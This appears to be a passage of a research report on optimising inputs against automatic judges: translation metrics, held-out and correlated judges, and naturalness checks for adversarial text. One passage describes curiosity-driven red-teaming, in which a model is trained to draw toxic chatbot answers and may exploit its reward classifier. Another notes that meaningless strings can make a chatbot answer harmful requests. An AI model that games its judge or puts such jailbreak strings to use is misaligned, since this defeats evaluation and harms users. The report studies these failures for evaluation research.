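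GEMBA's figure fell by less than a point, which is weak evidence by itself. Stronger evidence is that much harder topics were available by GEMBA's measure. After 2,000 rounds, the search guided by GEMBA had found topics with a difficulty of 16.6, while those found with MetricX were at 6.5.

The disagreement doesn't show which judge was wrong, though. MetricX may have detected real mistakes that GEMBA missed. GEMBA ran on the same model that produced a third of the translations, and a model may overlook its own mistakes. Someone who knows the languages would have to read the translations to settle this.

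When GEMBA guided the search, both figures rose, so MetricX partly confirms the result. But between 2,000 and 20,000 rounds, GEMBA's figure rose by 7.0 points and MetricX's by only 0.8. The two scales may not be equivalent, but MetricX's figure could have risen further, since it reached 20.1 in the other search. The evidence for most of the later gain therefore comes only from GEMBA.

The paper is also inconsistent about the starting scores, which affect how to read this result. The text gives a starting difficulty of 8.03 for MetricX, while the table's caption gives 3.56 for MetricX and 8.03 for GEMBA. If the caption is right, GEMBA's difficulty score fell from 8.03 to 5.7 in the search guided by MetricX, so the final topics were easier by GEMBA's measure than the starting ones. If the caption swaps the two judges, GEMBA's score rose from 3.56 to 5.7, and even this search found topics that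 were somewhat harder by both judges' measures.

### Averaging judges and stopping early

Xu and colleagues recommend two remedies. One is to guide the search by the average of two very different judges, so that an error made by only one of them counts half. In the earlier example, quality had a variance of 36 and judge error a variance of 64, so 36 percent of a drop in score reflected a real drop in quality. Averaging two such judges with independent errors halves the error variance to 32 and raises that share to 53 percent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the share rises only to 41 percent.

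In the experiment, the search guided by the average of both judges found topics that scored 15.3 on MetricX and 18.0 on GEMBA, which Xu and colleagues call the best trade-off. The topics found with GEMBA alone have a higher average over the two judges, 18.2 compared with 16.7. Unless the program rescaled the scores before averaging them, the combined search did worse at its own objective. Its advantage is that its topics are reasonably hard by both judges' scores, the lower of which is 15.3, compared with 12.7 for the search that used GEMBA alone.

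Jon and Bojar (2023), in *Breeding Machine Translations*, found a clearer benefit when searching for high-scoring translations. Their program starts with 40 candidate translations of a sentence and repeatedly combines them and swaps words, favouring the highest-scoring versions. They checked the results with UniTE, a held-out judge from a different team. When the program optimised COMET alone, the UniTE score rose for 54 percent of the sentences and fell for 39 percent. When it optimised the sum of COMET, a reference-free version of COMET and BLEU, which counts matching word sequences, the UniTE score rose for 62 percent and fell for 35 percent.

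The cost of adding a second judge depends on the model. Xu and colleagues estimate that 20,000 rounds cost $104, including $87 for web searches and $15 for GEMBA, so another judge at GEMBA's price would add about 14 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini, so Yang and colleagues used it only for periodic checks. Averaging the two judges' scores also makes both judges part of the objective, so checking the result requires a third judge.

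The other remedy is early stopping. One judge guides the search while the researchers monitor a second judge's score, and they stop when that score no longer improves. With GEMBA as the guide and MetricX as the monitor, they would stop at about 6,000 rounds. The next 14,000 rounds raised GEMBA's figure by only 0.4, so stopping would have saved money and lost very little.

When the roles were reversed, GEMBA's figure was already falling by the second measurement. Early stopping would have ended the search within 2,000 rounds, with topics that are fairly easy by GEMBA's measure. Stopping early can limit the damage from a poor guide, but it can't help the search find better texts.

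A judge used to decide when to stop is also no longer fully held out. Suppose a search is equally good at five checkpoints, and the monitoring judge's average score at each has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point. The checkpoint with the best score will then look about 1.2 points better than it is, on average. This is far less than the distortion from optimising the judge directly, but another judge or people should still score the final result.

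The same applies to data used to adjust a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that developers tuned on a subset of 15 software projects until it matched human labels 80 percent of the time. On the full set of 54, it matched them 51.9 percent of the time. If the full set includes the original 15 and all projects count equally, the judge matched human labels on only about 41 percent of the other 39.

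### Judges that share their mistakes

The main objection to a held-out judge is that it may share the first judge's blind spots. Many translation judges have similar designs and learned from similar human ratings. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) studies "metric interference", where the judge that evaluates a system, or a related judge, has also influenced the system's output.

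In one experiment, a system wrote 20 versions of each translation. A judge compared each version with the others as if they were reference translations, and the program kept the version with the highest average score. When BLEURT was the judge, scores from COMET, another judge, were also inflated relative to chrF, a simple measure that counts shared character sequences. The inflation was only somewhat weaker than when COMET was the judge. The two judges' scores for individual translations correlate closely (0.75). Some of the apparent inflation could come from chrF, which gives lower scores to good translations that use different words from the reference.

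In the 2024 WMT competition, one system used the automatic judge COMET to select its translations. Automatic judges ranked it first in every language pair, but human raters did not. Pombal and colleagues tested how well various judges reproduced the human ordering of this system and its competitors. COMET scored 0.828, MetricX and CometKiwi 0.822 and xCOMET 0.820, where 1 is perfect. Replacing COMET with one of these other judges would therefore not have helped.

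The paper's own remedy uses translations that COMET did not select to model how COMET's scores relate to those of several other judges. It then uses the other judges' scores to estimate what COMET should have given the selected translations. This also scored 0.828 overall, but did slightly better than COMET on the strongest systems (0.685 compared with 0.678).

Jon and Bojar's results show how much the choice of held-out judge matters. In one run, their program optimised translations for the reference-free COMET score, drawing new words from the candidate translations and a dictionary. UniTE's average fell from 0.30 to 0.03, so by that measure the translations became much worse. The average from another member of the COMET family hardly moved, from 0.0399 to 0.0398, so someone who had checked only with that judge would not have noticed a problem.

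Jon and Bojar also deliberately searched for translations on which the judges disagreed, allowing any English word. The search changed one translation from "Model was killed by chef." to "Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier", which the reference-free COMET scored higher. The program raised this judge's score while UniTE's fell for 95 percent of the 150 sentences, compared with 38 percent for the reference-based COMET. A fall of 0.001 was enough to count, so some of these disagreements may be trivial. Jon and Bojar concede that their held-out judges aren't strictly independent either, and suggest using several.

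Safety testers have relied on agreement between similar judges too. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to write prompts that draw toxic answers from a chatbot, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. To check whether the model was exploiting this classifier, they compared its scores for the answers with the scores from two other toxicity classifiers. They found correlations of 0.95 and 0.92 and concluded that the model was not exploiting it. But an exact copy of the first classifier would have a correlation of 1 with it, so a high correlation can also mean that the classifiers make the same mistakes.

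Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4 label thousands of the answers as toxic or not toxic. Their published table implies a correlation of only about 0.52 between GPT-4's labels and the classifier's. Part of the difference arises because yes-or-no labels carry less information than probabilities, and because the prompt defined toxicity very broadly.

The table is ambiguous about the classifier's precision in flagging toxic answers. According to its labels, the classifier flagged 44.5 percent of all answers, and GPT-4 agreed on 23.6 percent of all answers, or about half of those flagged. However, the precision and recall printed with the table, which describe the non-toxic answers, match its figures only if the axes are swapped. In that case, GPT-4 agreed with 87 percent of the flags.

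### How different the second judge has to be

Two good judges should agree to some extent because both respond to quality. What makes their agreement misleading is a correlation between their errors. If c is the correlation between two judges' scores and ρ the correlation between their errors, and both judges have the same error variance and errors unrelated to quality, then

c = (Var(Q) + ρ × Var(ε)) / (Var(Q) + Var(ε))

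If scores are normally distributed, the second judge's score for a selected text is expected to be c times as far below average as the first judge's, where c is the correlation between the two judges' scores. In the earlier example, the lowest of 1,000 scores was 32.4 points below average, while true quality was only 11.7 points below. If the second judge's errors are independent of the first's, c is 0.36 and its score is expected to be 11.7 points below average, which matches the true quality. If c is 0.75, the correlation between COMET and BLEURT, the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.61 and the expected drop is 24.3 points, more than twice the drop in true quality.

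For yes-or-no flags, the figure to look at is how often the second judge repeats the first judge's mistakes. Suppose 30 percent of the first judge's flags are genuine, and the second judge confirms 80 percent of the genuine ones. If it also confirms a share r of the false ones, the share of confirmed flags that are genuine is

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × r)

| False flags that the second judge repeats | Confirmed flags that are genuine |
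|---|---|
| 5% | 87% |
| 20% | 63% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 80% | 30% |

In the last row, the second judge adds no information because it confirms false flags as often as genuine ones.

Judges from different companies can still make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models choose the better of two answers and measured how strongly their errors correlated. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones.

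A second judge also has to be accurate, so a small model isn't necessarily the best choice. A judge that chose at random would make independent errors, but its verdicts would be useless. The small models were right on about 66 percent of the pairs, compared with 89 percent for the leading ones. When Hossain and colleagues added five small judges to six leading ones, the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. A majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3 percent, even though their errors were strongly correlated.

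Adding more judges of the same kind soon stops helping. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. With an average correlation of 0.39, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar ones could be worth more than 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, their verdict differed from that of most human annotators 9 percent of the time.

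These correlations come from ordinary test items, but a search picks out the first judge's mistakes, and the second judge may repeat those more often or less often than usual. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted labels. For a search, the labelled examples should come from the search's low-scoring outputs, for the same reason as in audits of safety flags. If people identify 100 false flags and the second judge repeats 20 of them, r is 20 percent, give or take 8 points. In the example above, between 55 and 74 percent of the confirmed flags would then be genuine.

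Before any labels exist, the best choice is probably an accurate judge that differs from the first in its training data, design and inputs. By that standard, GEMBA is a better check on CometKiwi than xCOMET is, because xCOMET learned from the same kind of human ratings as CometKiwi, while GEMBA needs none. After the search, researchers can also commission human translations of the few texts it selected, which give a reference-based judge information that the optimised judge lacked.

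## Checking grammar, naturalness and meaning

A second judge can't show whether an input was a fair test, so researchers also examine the input itself. They check whether it is grammatical, whether a person could plausibly have written it and, if it was edited from a real text, whether it keeps the original meaning.

Most of the methods come from research on classifiers, such as programs that sort film reviews into positive and negative. In that field, an attack is a program that makes small edits to a text until the classifier changes its answer. Researchers had no shared definition of a fair edit, so Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) proposed four constraints in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* and illustrated them with edits to Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

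| Constraint | What it requires | An edit that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | the text still means the same | "a winter's day" |
| Grammaticality | the edit adds no grammar errors | "Shall I compares thee" |
| Edit distance | only a few characters change | "a 5umm3r's day", with "compare" garbled too |
| Non-suspicion | readers don't suspect an alteration | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

The purpose of the test determines which constraints matter. "Gonna" looks suspicious in a sonnet but not in a text message. An edit has to preserve the meaning if the test keeps the original's label, as tests on film reviews do, but most translation searches can drop that constraint. The edited text must still mean something, though, and without a comparison to the original, none of the other three constraints guarantees that. "It was my cable to assist you today", from Kalikman and colleagues' search,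 is grammatical but has no clear meaning.

### Matching a threshold to human judgement

Morris and colleagues tested two well-known attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. The attacks' developers had reported that the edits preserved meaning. For each combination of attack and dataset, Morris and colleagues took 100 edited reviews and had ten people compare each one with its original. The raters scored their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers required an average of at least 4, but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one review, TextFooler had changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

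Earlier studies often asked how similar the two texts were. Morris and colleagues advise against this wording because people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

Both attacks did have an automatic check on meaning, but it was too lenient. TextFooler allowed a replacement if the embeddings of the old and new words had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, where 1 is the maximum. Morris and colleagues used human ratings to find better thresholds:

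1. They showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. After grouping the answers by similarity, they set the minimum for words at 0.9.
2. Keeping that minimum, they ran the attack with five different minimums for the similarity of whole passages, from 0.95 to 0.99.
3. Ten people rated each of 100 edited texts from every run.
4. The researchers chose 0.98, where raters on average agreed that the edits preserved the meaning.

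The people in step 3 rated texts that the attack had produced. As with safety flags, ordinary examples would be a poor guide, because an attack keeps only the swaps that change the classifier's answer, and swaps that change the meaning are more likely to do that. Researchers therefore have to repeat the calibration when they change the attack or the program that computes the embeddings.

With the new thresholds and an added grammar check, the average ratings on three datasets rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. The attack's success rate fell from over 80 percent to under 20 percent on all five datasets tested. On the short film reviews, for example, it fell from 86.6 to 10.6 percent.

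A strict threshold also rejects good edits, so the stricter version's results don't mean that nearly all the earlier successes were unfair. For example, the original TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which is fairly harmless, but the stricter version found no acceptable edit for that review. Even with an average of 4, individual edits can still change the meaning.

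The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in the success rate. Removing it brought the rate back up to between 53 and 87 percent, while removing the grammar check raised it by less than 2 points. The grammar check probably had little left to reject, since a word that closely resembles the original usually fits the same position in the sentence.

Lenient constraints can also make one search look better than another. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but when Morris and colleagues gave both the same constraints, GeneticAttack's search did slightly better. Comparisons of translation searches have the same problem if one search produces less natural texts than the other.

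### What 378 readers noticed

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a much larger survey, with 378 people and nine attacks that change whole words. The texts were reviews of up to 50 words. Each participant first saw five original reviews and five edited versions of other reviews, in mixed order. For each one, they labelled the sentiment, rated the grammar and clarity, and guessed whether a computer had altered it. Later they compared four more edited reviews with their originals.

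| | Original reviews | Edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' label matches the dataset's | 88.8% | 71.9% |
| Readers suspect a computer altered the text | 21.4% | 60.3% |
| Clarity of meaning, from 1 to 4 | 3.44 | 2.60 |

Readers compared the versions and rated whether the edits preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (no) to 4 (yes). The average rating was 2.11.

Readers disagreed with the dataset's label on 28 percent of the edited reviews, but also on 11 percent of the originals, so the edits explain only part of the 28 percent. If the edits either reversed a review's sentiment or left it intact, about 22 percent of the reviews would have been reversed. If the edits instead made some reviews so unclear that readers had to guess, about 44 percent would have become that unclear. The disagreement rate was 12.5 percent for one attack and 44.6 percent for two others, which is close to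 the rate expected from guessing.

The survey may exaggerate how bad typical edits are. Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled lightly and heavily edited texts evenly, with up to 40 percent of the words changed, and readers found the heavily edited ones more suspicious and less clear.

Readers reported new grammar errors in 40.6 percent of the edited texts, but the grammar checker LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7 percent. People may count a badly chosen word as a grammar error, while the checker finds only the kinds of error it was built to detect.

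Dyrmishi and colleagues also conclude that readers' judgments of grammar did not match their judgments of naturalness. According to their table, readers suspected a computer in 44.6 percent of cases where they saw grammar errors and in 73.0 percent where they saw none. The table probably has the grammar answers reversed, since it would be odd for errors to make a text look more natural. On the questionnaire, readers answered whether the text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant no errors, but the analysis seems to treat "yes" as meaning errors.

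Other results in the study suggest the same thing. The attacks whose texts supposedly contained the most errors when readers saw them alone added the fewest errors in the direct comparison, and the two figures have a correlation of −0.91 across the nine attacks. Readers also supposedly found fewer errors in heavily edited texts, while LanguageTool found more.

If the answers are reversed, readers suspected 73 percent of the texts they considered ungrammatical and 45 percent of those they considered grammatical, so grammar matters for naturalness. But 45 percent is about twice the rate for original reviews, so good grammar alone doesn't make a text look natural. The 40.6 percent figure comes from a separate question, so the reversal doesn't affect it.

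Clarity was even more strongly related to naturalness. Readers suspected a computer in 87 percent of the edited texts whose meaning they rated as not clear, but in 26 percent of those they rated as very clear.

### What the automatic checks miss

People can't rate every candidate during a search, so researchers use automatic checks, each of which covers only part of what makes a text a fair input.

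A rule-based checker such as LanguageTool is good at catching mechanical errors. In Morris and colleagues' examples, it found "a" or "an" before a plural word 294 times in the edited texts and 20 times in the originals. But when TextFooler changes "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", there is no grammatical error to flag. The checker can also be too strict with real writing. It counted more than twice as many errors in the original WMT25 texts as in the rewrites by Zogaj and colleagues' trained model, although people rated the grammar of the two about equally.

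Acceptability classifiers usually learn from short example sentences in linguistics publications, which have little in common with social media posts. The labels also mainly concern grammar, so a classifier may accept Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless.

Even on sentences that nobody has optimised, such models match human ratings only moderately well. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reviews experiments in which the best models' predictions correlated at 0.70 to 0.74 with human acceptability ratings, leaving about half of the variation unexplained. People also rate good and bad sentences more similarly when they see them within a longer text, so a sentence that fails a check on its own might seem acceptable in a document.

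Ungrammatical text can have low perplexity, as in Kalikman and colleagues' two-phase search, and a correct sentence can have high perplexity because it contains a rare name or technical term. A strict perplexity limit could remove the sentence about the pilot's "unusual attitudes" along with the nonsense, and translation systems often make real mistakes on specialised sentences like that one.

Embedding similarity is meant to measure whether an edit preserves the meaning. Scores from the model TextFooler used to embed whole sentences have a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings on a standard similarity test. Yet TextFooler changed a review that called a film "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which removes the criticism. High similarity to a sensible seed text also doesn't guarantee that the new text makes sense, because one wrong word may hardly change the embedding.

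### Asking a language model

Grammar and naturalness are separate qualities. One of MT-breaker's texts is "Heheh not one, two, but three!!!11!oneeleven", an old internet joke about people who let go of the shift key while typing exclamation marks. It is bad English but natural online writing. The alliterative sentence about the grizzled grackle is grammatical but unlike anything most people would write.

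Researchers measure naturalness directly by prompting a language model to rate it. In Zouhar and colleagues' prompt, the top rating means that a text is fully human-like and would occur in a corpus. When Zogaj and colleagues used a similar prompt with Llama, its ratings went up for their rewrites, while people's ratings went down. Zogaj and colleagues suggest that people may be more sensitive than the model to nested clauses and unusual phrasing, and they treat the model's ratings as a rough diagnostic.

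Studies of other kinds of ratings reach different conclusions about how far to trust language models. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small models' general quality ratings with human ones. The correlation was 0.275 for Llama 3 8B and 0.340 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so even the better model's ratings explained only about 12 percent of the variation in human ratings. The paper's main point is that a model can give nearly the same score every time and still disagree with people, so repeating the prompt does not test accuracy. But *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) found very high correlations between model and human ratings of conversations for qualities such as coherence and fit with the context. Coherence may be easier to rate than naturalness, and neither result concerns texts that an optimiser has changed.

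*Explain-then-Process* (2025) reports that when language models judge whether a sentence is grammatical, they typically begin by paraphrasing or translating it, which often hides the feature that makes it unacceptable. Naturalness ratings could fail in the same way. A model that reads "run interests of our athletes" as "running interests" may rate its own correction instead of the original phrase.

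Researchers can calibrate a model's ratings the way Morris and colleagues calibrated their similarity thresholds, by sampling texts from the search at several levels of the model's rating and having people rate them. If people find texts the model rates at 90 no more natural than texts it rates at 70, a stricter threshold won't help.

### Why test unnatural inputs at all?

Some researchers and practitioners think it is a mistake to exclude unnatural inputs, because real users make typing errors, mix languages and paste in text with broken formatting. A translation system that works only on clean sentences will translate their text badly.

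Zouhar and colleagues' interviews show that some specialists test such inputs on purpose. The seven participants had each spent at least two years developing or evaluating translation systems. The researchers asked them to find a system's weaknesses while thinking aloud. Many began with idioms, archaic expressions or song lyrics, and all of them at some point took a text from the internet and edited it. Several also tried input that most automatic checks would reject:

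| Kind of input | Participants who considered it |
|---|---|
| Wrong formatting | 5 of 7 |
| Mixed or incorrect languages | 4 of 7 |
| The same words repeated many times | 3 of 7 |
| Ungrammatical sentences | 2 of 7 |
| Random characters | 2 of 7 |

They hoped to trigger unexpected behaviour such as hallucination, where the translation contains things that aren't in the source. When an approach produced no errors, two participants gave up after one or two attempts and three after about ten. Seven people are too few to show how common these habits are.

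The case is stronger in safety testing, where attackers don't care whether a prompt looks natural. If a meaningless string of characters makes a chatbot answer a harmful request, the chatbot has failed, because it could have refused. Morris and colleagues likewise accept that some situations need fewer constraints. People who download a pirated document, for example, don't mind obvious alterations if they can still read it.

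### Does practice on unrealistic inputs help with realistic ones?

Unrealistic examples are also easy to produce. If training on them protected a system against realistic attacks too, naturalness would matter little. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether it does in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, using text classifiers and detectors for malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

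For text, the unrealistic attack was DeepWordBug, which misspells words, as in "pKorly executed comedy", and the realistic attack was TextFooler. For botnets, the unrealistic attack changed the recorded properties of network traffic without keeping them consistent. For malware, it changed the numbers that describe a program, with no guarantee that any working program would match them. The table shows how often each system still gave the right answer under a realistic attack.

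| Task | No extra training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on unrealistic examples gave complete protection for botnet traffic, some for text and almost none for malware. With botnets, realistic and unrealistic attacks both relied mainly on changing the amount of data sent from one network port, so training against one also stopped the other. With malware, the two kinds of attack changed the data in different ways. Using up to four times as many unrealistic examples brought no further benefit for text or malware.

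The text results depend on treating TextFooler as realistic, although human raters found that its edits often changed the meaning. To support this choice, Dyrmishi and colleagues ran LanguageTool's spelling correction on both attacks' successful texts, which filtered out 87.4 percent of DeepWordBug's but only 7.3 percent of TextFooler's. But a spelling check can't catch a correctly spelled word with the wrong meaning, which is TextFooler's typical fault. The experiment shows that training on misspellings gives limited protection against bad synonyms, and natural texts could give a different result.

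### When the system can cope but the judge can't

An odd input can still expose a real failure if a good output exists. Suppose a leaflet says "Take two tabelts daily". A competent translator would recognise "tablets", so a system that translates the word as "tables" has failed. Random characters can also have a good translation, which is to copy them, so a system that turns them into a fluent sentence about the weather has failed too.

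The judge may also score the correct translation of the misspelled leaflet too low, because it was trained mostly on clean source texts and doesn't match "tabelts" with the word for tablets. It could equally miss the mistake in the wrong translation. MT-breaker allows only grammatical edits, which makes the scores more trustworthy but leaves untested how well the translation system handles typing errors.

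Researchers can test odd inputs without relying on the judge to interpret them. If they add typing errors to a text that has a human translation, that translation remains correct, so a judge can compare the system's output with it without using the misspelled source. If the input is random characters, a simple program can check whether the output copies them. In safety testing, a classifier can assess the chatbot's answer alongside the plain harmful request, without the meaningless string the optimiser added.
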